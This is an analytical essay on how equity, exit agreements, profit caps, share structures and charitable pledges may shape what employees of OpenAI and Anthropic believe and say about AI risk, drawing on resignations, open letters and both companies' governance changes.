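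According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former staff on 23 May that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the clause unless it was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that this freed most of them. But Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let its critics take part in share sales. Ordinary confidentiality duties also remained, including those Kokotajlo had accepted when he joined.

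Kokotajlo may therefore still own the stake he is known for giving up. But he risked losing it when he refused, because he couldn't know that OpenAI would back down. If he thought he had an even chance of losing $1.7 million, his expected loss was $850,000.

The terms make it hard to learn anything from the silence of people who left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024. Suppose 100 people left, 30 of them were worried about safety, and 27 of those 30 agreed to the terms. The public would hear from three critics and might conclude that only 3% of the people who left were worried.

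When OpenAI retreated from its exit terms, most former staff became freer to criticise the company, while their shares and what they knew stayed the same. This was a rough test of how much criticism the terms had been holding back. If it was a great deal, much of it should have come out that summer. Some did, but most former staff still made no public statement. They may have had little to say, or they may have worried about future share sales, confidentiality or their friends at the company.

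### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days after OpenAI's message, eleven of its current and former employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six withheld their names. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators. They also wanted protection for people who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed.

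Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges lacking in detail. In the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time.

The signers' agreements forbade them to reveal more, so the letter doesn't show whether they knew alarming secrets or had only general fears. The 2026 trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit offers a partial check, because former OpenAI leaders had to answer questions under oath. Their most damaging testimony was about Altman's honesty, and little of it was about hidden dangers in the models. But the case concerned OpenAI's structure, so the lawyers had little reason to ask about such dangers.

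### What Coxon gave up and what he kept

Jacob Coxon worked on GPT-4o at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. A week before he resigned, he switched from training models to making them safer, but he still had what he called a "feeling of impending doom". He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

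Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and Coxon left after four. He didn't say how large his grant was. If it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years (both figures are invented for illustration), $500,000 would have vested had he stayed two more months. He could have waited and then issued the same warning, so leaving when he did is good evidence that he meant it. He said the cost barely affected his decision.

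Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, however. He told Axios in September that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true, but he could still gain from a rise in the valuation of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* describes a conversation at Stanford in which the political scientist Rob Reich asked why he hadn't given up his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied. "I agree, it's blood money." He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. He has not disclosed the size of his stake, which could be worth millions given how much stock OpenAI grants its staff.

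Reich suggested that Coxon would have more moral credibility if he gave the money away. That may be true, but if he expects a slowdown to lower the value of his shares, calling for one goes against his financial interest, so keeping them doesn't make his warning less believable. The shares would count against him only if alarm raised OpenAI's value, and there is no good evidence that it does. His sacrifice was still smaller than the headlines implied, because he gave up only the shares he had not yet earned.

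Coxon's account contains little new evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it do so. There is also no sign that he became more worried after leaving. He had chosen Anthropic because he cared about safety, and he signed the July letter while working there. By November he was less sure he should have left. He said he might have more impact doing safety research inside a company and did not rule out going back.

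### A former employee who changed his mind

Shaya Zarkesh is the clearest example of someone whose views changed after he left. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and quit about three months before the company's listing. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He then had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, AI safety researchers and journalists, and was surprised by how much his perspective shifted. He writes that he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

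He says he came to doubt that Anthropic's competitors were as untrustworthy as he and his colleagues had assumed, not that his estimate of the danger from AI changed. Anthropic's staff have an incentive to think badly of OpenAI, because a more charitable view would weaken their argument that someone worse would otherwise build the technology. Coxon had made a similar complaint in September, when he told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

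Both accounts fit the more refined version of Sinclair's idea, in which a stake affects people's belief that their own company should carry on but doesn't reduce their fear of AI. However, these are only two accounts, and Zarkesh may have read what Coxon said before writing his letter.

Zarkesh also describes a stake that isn't mainly financial. He writes that people whose identities are rooted in altruism find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful.

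After nearly two years at Anthropic, he had probably vested a substantial number of shares. If he kept most of them, he changed his mind while he still stood to gain from the company's success, so the conversations, or no longer having to defend his daily work, explain the change better than money does. Money would be a more plausible explanation if he had sold all his shares.

His account of his own bias should also be read with some caution. People are unreliable judges of why they once believed something, and someone who has just left a job has a reason to think he sees more clearly now. He may have swapped one group of like-minded people for another. His letter is more credible because he doesn't vilify his former colleagues, and he praises Anthropic for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving researchers to safety work.

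### Other well-known departures

Several other people have left with public criticism or warnings, for quite different reasons.

| Who left | Stated reason | Known cost | View of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | To discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google | Probably small; he was 75 and had sold his start-up to Google ten years earlier | Became more worried shortly before he left |
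| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Not public; he joined Anthropic within two weeks | Already very worried while at OpenAI |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT could lead the company to manipulate users | Not public | Her criticism was not about extinction |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The world was "in peril" from AI and other crises, and he wanted to live by his values | Not public; he left nine months before the listing | No known change |
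| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Google's deal with the Pentagon | Not public | He objected mainly to military and surveillance uses |

Hinton's case best fits the idea that employees hold back their views about risk. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he left Google so that he could speak freely, though he insisted that the company had acted responsibly. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but before he resigned he saw the latest language models and decided it could come much sooner. At the end of 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%, up from an earlier 10%. Leaving Google could explain this small rise, but AI had also improved a great deal by then.

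Leike led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI. In a 2023 interview, while he still worked there, he put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 90%, so OpenAI had not stopped him from believing in the danger or from saying so. When he left, he complained about the company's priorities.

He may also have gained financially from the move. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between his departure and early 2026, but Anthropic stock granted in 2024 had gained far more by the time the company listed. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it granted him, and he could hardly have predicted the rise. Still, leaving for a rival is much weaker evidence of principle than leaving with no job to go to, even if principle was the only motive.

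Before resigning, Turner tried to change Google's decision from inside the company. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, he got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon deal. He thought the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google replied that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Like Hitzig's, his resignation shows that he was willing to leave over a principle, but newspapers sometimes include such cases in lists of researchers who quit because they feared an AI catastrophe.

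### Sincere people can be wrong

Someone who gives up a fortune probably believes what she says, but she may still be wrong, since people have given up their savings for mistaken causes.

In a large company, somebody may well resign in alarm whether or not the work is dangerous. Suppose a company whose work is safe loses an average of five people a year to public resignations over safety, and a company whose work is dangerous loses ten. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 99.3% at the safe company and almost 100% at the dangerous one. An outsider who thought a company equally likely to be either kind would therefore learn almost nothing from hearing that at least one person had resigned this way. If she counted exactly ten such resignations in a year, she should become about 87% confident that the work was dangerous.

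The number of resignations is less informative if people influence one another. Nolan reports that Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether they should keep their heads down or call for different conditions. If nine colleagues resigned too because they trusted his judgement, the ten resignations would be little stronger evidence than one.

A resignation is more useful as evidence when the person has seen something outsiders haven't and can describe it in enough detail for others to check. The most useful evidence from a resignation so far is probably OpenAI's exit papers, because anyone can read them and doesn't have to rely on Kokotajlo's word. Forecasts of extinction are harder to check, and most of the arguments behind them are already public.

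### New incentives after leaving

People who leave an AI company acquire new incentives. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, and it would attract less attention if AI turned out to be unremarkable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". He may be reporting their views accurately, but his organisation matters more if companies cannot be trusted to police themselves.

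On the day Anthropic listed, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. He would disappoint them if he said he had been too pessimistic, so his new fame gives him a reason not to. But his public doubts about leaving suggest that he doesn't say only what his supporters want to hear.

For most people these rewards are small compared with equity in a frontier AI company. Few books earn as much as a $10 million shareholding, and only a handful of former employees become famous. Social rewards could still matter a lot, since Zarkesh thinks his surroundings and identity distorted his judgement at Anthropic.

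### The many who stay

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, estimated in a 2025 report that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures are rough and predate the large rise in Anthropic's value in 2026. Zarkesh also reports that few people leave Anthropic.

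Anthropic had the highest retention, and its staff later signed the July letter at the highest rate of the companies compared. So worry about AI evidently doesn't make most people leave, and it may even keep them at a company they consider more careful than its rivals. Equity could also explain the high retention, because leaving a company whose shares are rising fast is expensive. Retention rates can't distinguish between these reasons or measure how many people stay but keep their doubts to themselves.

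The famous resignations are unusual. If OpenAI lost a third of its roughly 4,000 employees over two years, more than 1,300 people would leave, and only a tiny fraction of that number have published warnings. The rest presumably left for better pay, a start-up, a family move or a break, and reporters had no reason to ask them about extinction risk.

Companies nevertheless seem to take the threat of resignations seriously. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that objections and departures change what companies do, because companies fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. But Coxon said at Stanford that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus. If he is right, sounding worried helps companies keep staff as well as hire them.

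Layoffs could provide a better test of how financial stakes affect belief, as they could for oil workers. Meta, for example, cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025. Researchers could ask those workers whether their views on AI's dangers have changed since then and whether they have sold their shares. Some may resent Meta for dismissing them, so the survey should also ask about other companies' models.

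## Do capped profits, equity pledges and nonprofit control reduce the bias?

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to limit financial stakes in their companies, or to give power to people who have none. OpenAI capped the profits its investors and staff could earn and put a nonprofit in charge of the business. Anthropic lets trustees who own no shares choose most of its board, and its founders have promised most of their equity to charity.

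Capped profits, equity pledges and nonprofit control were meant to spread the proceeds of AI more widely and to stop shareholders from dictating to the company. They weren't designed mainly to protect people's judgement, but they could still reduce bias, depending on how they change the incentives of the people inside.

### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm to raise money. It capped what investors and employees could earn from the new arm and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach the cap after returning $1 billion. Later investors would have different caps, according to Fortune (2019).

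OpenAI's hundredfold cap on investors' returns looked almost meaningless at the time. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) compared it with the return from investing early in a very successful start-up. Few investments come near that, and an investor whose return is still below the cap gains as much from each extra dollar of profit as an uncapped one.

A high cap can still affect decisions with an extreme upside. In an invented example, the investor with $10 million in the company must choose between two plans. A careful plan is certain to make her stake worth $400 million, while racing ahead gives an even chance of $2 billion or nothing. The table shows her average payout under different caps.

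| Cap | Careful plan | Racing ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | $1 billion |
| 100 times her investment | $400 million | $500 million |
| 10 times her investment | $100 million | $50 million |

The hundredfold cap removes most of the advantage of racing, but racing still pays better. Only the tenfold cap makes the careful plan more profitable. The tenfold cap should also give her less reason to hope that racing is safe, since she can't profit from a runaway success.

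OpenAI agreed to lower caps with later investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that each investor negotiated its own cap, and that Altman said in 2021 that the figure was in "single digits now". The caps were later reported to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a tenfold cap would exceed 60 times the investment after ten years.

A less famous OpenAI rule from 2019 dealt with conflicts of interest more directly. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the for-profit at one time, and only those without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. This resembles the rule that stops auditors from owning shares in their clients. But disinterested directors still need the cooperation of people who hold equity, as OpenAI's board discovered when it dismissed Altman in 2023.

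### What replaced the cap

OpenAI abolished its profit caps in the restructuring it announced on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation still controls the business but now holds conventional shares, which rise in value in proportion to other shareholders'. Its stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time (*From Carnegie to Claude*, The New Indian Express), which is more than the Gates Foundation's endowment.

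A month earlier, the chair of OpenAI's board had argued in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the change would let the company raise the capital it needed, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the business.

Critics thought the nonprofit had given up far too much. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes Greg Brockman's description of success under the old system, in which "all but a fraction is returned to the world", and cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps would have limited investors and staff to about $272 billion.

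Roughly speaking, the nonprofit would then have received nothing from the first $272 billion and everything above it. Under the new system it gets 26% of OpenAI's total value. Either system would give the nonprofit about $96 billion if OpenAI were worth about $368 billion. At the 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26% stake is worth about $222 billion, but the old caps would have left the nonprofit $580 billion. This comparison favors the old system, because investors might have refused to pay for growth they couldn't share in, and OpenAI might never have become so valuable.

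The timing matters more for bias than the amount. In 2019 the cap was too remote to influence many people. By October 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, nearly twice Levine's total, so people who had reached their caps would have gained nothing more from growth. OpenAI removed the caps around the time they would have started to influence people.

However, the old system created a conflict of interest, because the nonprofit that was supposed to restrain the company would also have received every extra dollar above the caps. Its directors would not have kept the money, but they could have seen many good uses for it. The Foundation now gains 26 cents from each extra dollar.

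The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring on conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

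According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, four of the eight board members plausibly don't qualify as independent. OpenAI decided that they do, and the attorneys general apparently accepted this provided that a director is neither an employee nor a manager. A director could pass that test and still have investments that depend on OpenAI's success.

Telling directors to consider only the mission might stop one who knows a model is dangerous and wants to sell it anyway, but it would do little about one who has convinced herself that the model is safe. Bazerman and Loewenstein made the same objection to harsher penalties for auditors. Kolter's committee is a better safeguard because it lets someone else make the decision.

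### Votes without money at Anthropic

Anthropic never capped its profits. It tries to protect its mission by separating votes from money, using five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
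| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the founders wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety while still allowing investors to profit. But Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time that this status gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". Shareholders would find it harder to sue the board for putting safety first, but he knew of no way for the public to sue it for failing to do so.

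The trust is the part of Anthropic's structure most like OpenAI's old board of disinterested directors. Its trustees own no equity in the company and include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. The trust chooses four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit points out, but it could choose directors who would.

The founders have the decisive vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the single Class F share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a founder leaves the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The Class F share starts to lose its power when only two founders or their successors remain.

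The founders can also help dissolve the trust, which would take the approval of all seven plus a majority of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also reports that staff receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the equity they have pledged to charity. If those shares count in a vote on the trust, the employees who have pledged the most equity will have the most say.

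Anthropic's case for this structure is that ordinary shareholders might push it to take risks for profit. In its prospectus, it called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. It gave examples of business it had already turned down, such as image and video generation, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. (This might also have been good business, since much of its growth has come from its programming tool.)

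The founders' veto also fixes a weakness in the original trust, which a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule. Critics had imagined an investor buying up shares, installing managers who cared only about profit and then selling at a higher price. That would now require every founder's consent. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that issuing more shares won't dilute the founders' votes.

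Critics now worry more about people inside the company. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". The blog thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reports that Anthropic uses an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

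These critics have identified the structure's main limitation in reducing bias. It protects Anthropic from outside investors by giving power to seven people who each have about $20 billion in the company. If a pause cut the share price by 30%, a founder with nearly all his wealth in Anthropic would lose almost 30% of it, while a pension fund with 0.5% of its money there would lose 0.15% of its assets. The fund might even favour the pause, because an AI disaster could damage the hundreds of other companies whose shares it owns.

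The trustees avoid this problem, but they depend on Anthropic for much of what they know about its models. They could also face the same difficulty as OpenAI's old board if they acted against the wishes of staff with $232 billion at stake.

### What a founder keeps

Dario Amodei announced the founders' pledge in January 2026 in an essay about the risks of AI. He gave inequality as his reason, saying he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026), and noted that Elon Musk was already richer than John D. Rockefeller had been. At the time, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion. At the listing price, the 80% they had promised was worth $112 billion in total, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

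A founder with 240 million shares, slightly fewer than any of the seven has, owned $19.9 billion of stock at $83 a share. If he gives away 80%, or $15.9 billion, he keeps about $4 billion. The table shows what he and his chosen causes would lose if a pause then cut the share price by 30%. Two rows show arrangements the founders have not adopted.

| Arrangement | He keeps | His loss | His causes' loss |
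|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $19.9 billion | $6 billion | None |
| 80% pledged in shares | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 80% given away and sold before the fall | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | None |
| Everything above $1 billion pledged | $1 billion | None | $6 billion |

The pledge cuts the founder's personal loss by four-fifths in dollars, but he still loses 30% of what he keeps. If people feel losses in proportion to their wealth, the pledge doesn't change how much this one hurts. If he had instead promised to keep only $1 billion, the whole loss would come out of the donation, and he would have just as much after the fall as before. Such a fixed limit applies the idea behind OpenAI's profit cap to one person's fortune.

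Someone with $4 billion can buy almost anything that someone with $20 billion can. If the founders agree with Brockman that $1 billion is enough, wanting more money to spend probably had little influence on them even before the pledge.

The prospectus describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable, with no date or named recipients, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which cites Fortune. The founders also couldn't have fulfilled it at the listing, because of the lock-up on their shares.

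A donor whose pledge has no deadline can justify waiting while his shares rise, since he will have more to give later. The Giving Pledge, whose members promise at least half their wealth to charity during their lives, is one example. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites a finding that the combined wealth of its original American members had grown by 283% in 15 years. Many have given away large sums, but much of the money went to private foundations, which may hold it for decades.

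Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson.

### The staff match

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged to donate shares under a company matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company could add $53 billion.

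Employees' pledges seem firmer than the founders'. The Anthropic employee who doubted that equity affected their judgement said they had made a legally binding pledge of half their shares, the most the company would match. But the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales, so most of the shares can't reach charities until spring 2027.

The match increases the amount of money that depends on Anthropic's share price. The engineer described earlier, who has $10 million in shares and $1 million in savings, would lose $3 million, or 27% of her wealth, if the shares fell 30%. If she pledges half her shares and receives the three-for-one match, her causes can expect $20 million. The same fall then costs her $1.5 million, or 25% of her remaining wealth, and costs her causes $6 million. Her own loss has halved, but the combined loss has risen from $3 million to $7.5 million.

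Anthropic's own charitable fund depends even more heavily on the share price. The company has committed 5% of its shares to the fund, worth about $71 billion at $83 each. That stake may rise by two percentage points once Anthropic's value has grown by half, in which case a 50% rise in the share price would roughly double the fund to $148 billion.

### Hoping for one's causes

Critics object that donated money still depends on the company's success, so a pledge only replaces a wish to be rich with a wish to help one's causes. The Anthropic employee who pledged half their shares agreed that having donations "riding on Anthropic's success is still a source of bias", but wrote that their own pledge hardly added to it. Colleagues who care about similar causes had already pledged far more, so the employee estimated that, without their own pledge, they would still have 99% as much altruistic reason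 to want Anthropic to succeed.

This reasoning is sound for one person but not for the whole staff. If 100 colleagues who favour the same causes each pledge $5 million, each can truthfully say that her pledge adds only 1% to the $500 million they all hope to see spent, but together the pledges provide all of it. The prospect of that money could also bias an employee who pledged nothing, if she shared their causes.

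A charitable stake has one advantage over a selfish one, because someone who wants to help strangers should count the lives a pause would save. Someone who wants money for herself loses by a pause even if it saves many strangers. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting its fund, the founders' pledge and the staff match. Those shares were worth roughly $300 billion at the listing, so a 30% fall in their value would cost good causes $90 billion. If charities could save a life for every $5,000 (an optimistic assumption for such a huge sum), that money could have saved 18 million lives.

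With about 8.2 billion people in the world, a pause would prevent more deaths on average than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Amodei puts that chance at 10% or more, so reducing it by one-fiftieth would be enough. A generous employee who reasoned carefully could easily support a pause even though it would leave the causes she supports with much less money.

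But the answer depends on an estimate that is easily biased. She should support a pause by Anthropic alone if she thinks it would reduce the risk by one percentage point, but oppose it if she thinks rivals would carry on and the reduction would be only 0.1 points. Nobody can measure the actual reduction, and her hopes for her causes give her a reason to believe the lower figure. Among staff who already believe in the danger, this is also the estimate that a financial stake seems most likely to distort.

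She may also find it harder to suspect a generous motive than a selfish one. If Moore and colleagues are right that pay gives people an excuse not to believe what they argue, a donor lacks that excuse. Zarkesh's account of altruists at Anthropic is consistent with this.

Nobody has measured how much a charitable stake affects belief. One could test this using Anthropic's donation match, because longer-serving staff have their gifts of shares matched three to one and newer staff only one to one. If a charitable stake biases people, employees who just qualified for the better rate should be more convinced that Anthropic must keep operating than those who just missed it. Both groups should have similar personal wealth if their options had similar prices, so wealth would be unlikely to explain the difference.

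If employees donated their shares early and the charities sold them at once, much of the problem would go away. A later fall in Anthropic's share price couldn't reduce the money a charity had already received. The donor would still have a reason to want a high price for her next gift, but a weaker one each year. Paying only cash to staff who evaluate risk would go further, because they would have no shares that could benefit them or a charity.

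The donations could also spread the bias to people who have never worked at Anthropic. According to UA.News, staff and institutions expect much of the money to go to AI safety research and to organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available money. Some of these organisations employ the people best able to criticise Anthropic. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express that nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". A safety researcher whose salary comes from donated Anthropic shares would have a small stake in the company.

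### Status and power

The founders would lose almost no power by giving away shares. World Journal reports that a founder stays in Founder LLC as long as he keeps at least 2% of the ordinary shares he held at the listing. He could give away 98% of them, keep about $400 million and still vote on how to use the Class F share. With less money at stake, he should be a better judge of whether to pause, but he would have as much reason as before to want Anthropic to remain important.

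A founder whose company leads the industry meets presidents, testifies to legislatures and may believe that he is shaping history. A pause that let a rival overtake Anthropic would threaten all of that for its founders. A leader can want his company to win even if he owns little of it, as Altman does at OpenAI, where he has no direct stake.

Large donations also bring influence. A founder with $15.9 billion to give away can decide which charities grow and which research gets done, particularly if he gives through a foundation he controls. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that once people hear of such a fortune, anyone who can find the owner's phone number "will just be knocking down their door". The founder would lose most of this influence if Anthropic's shares collapsed.
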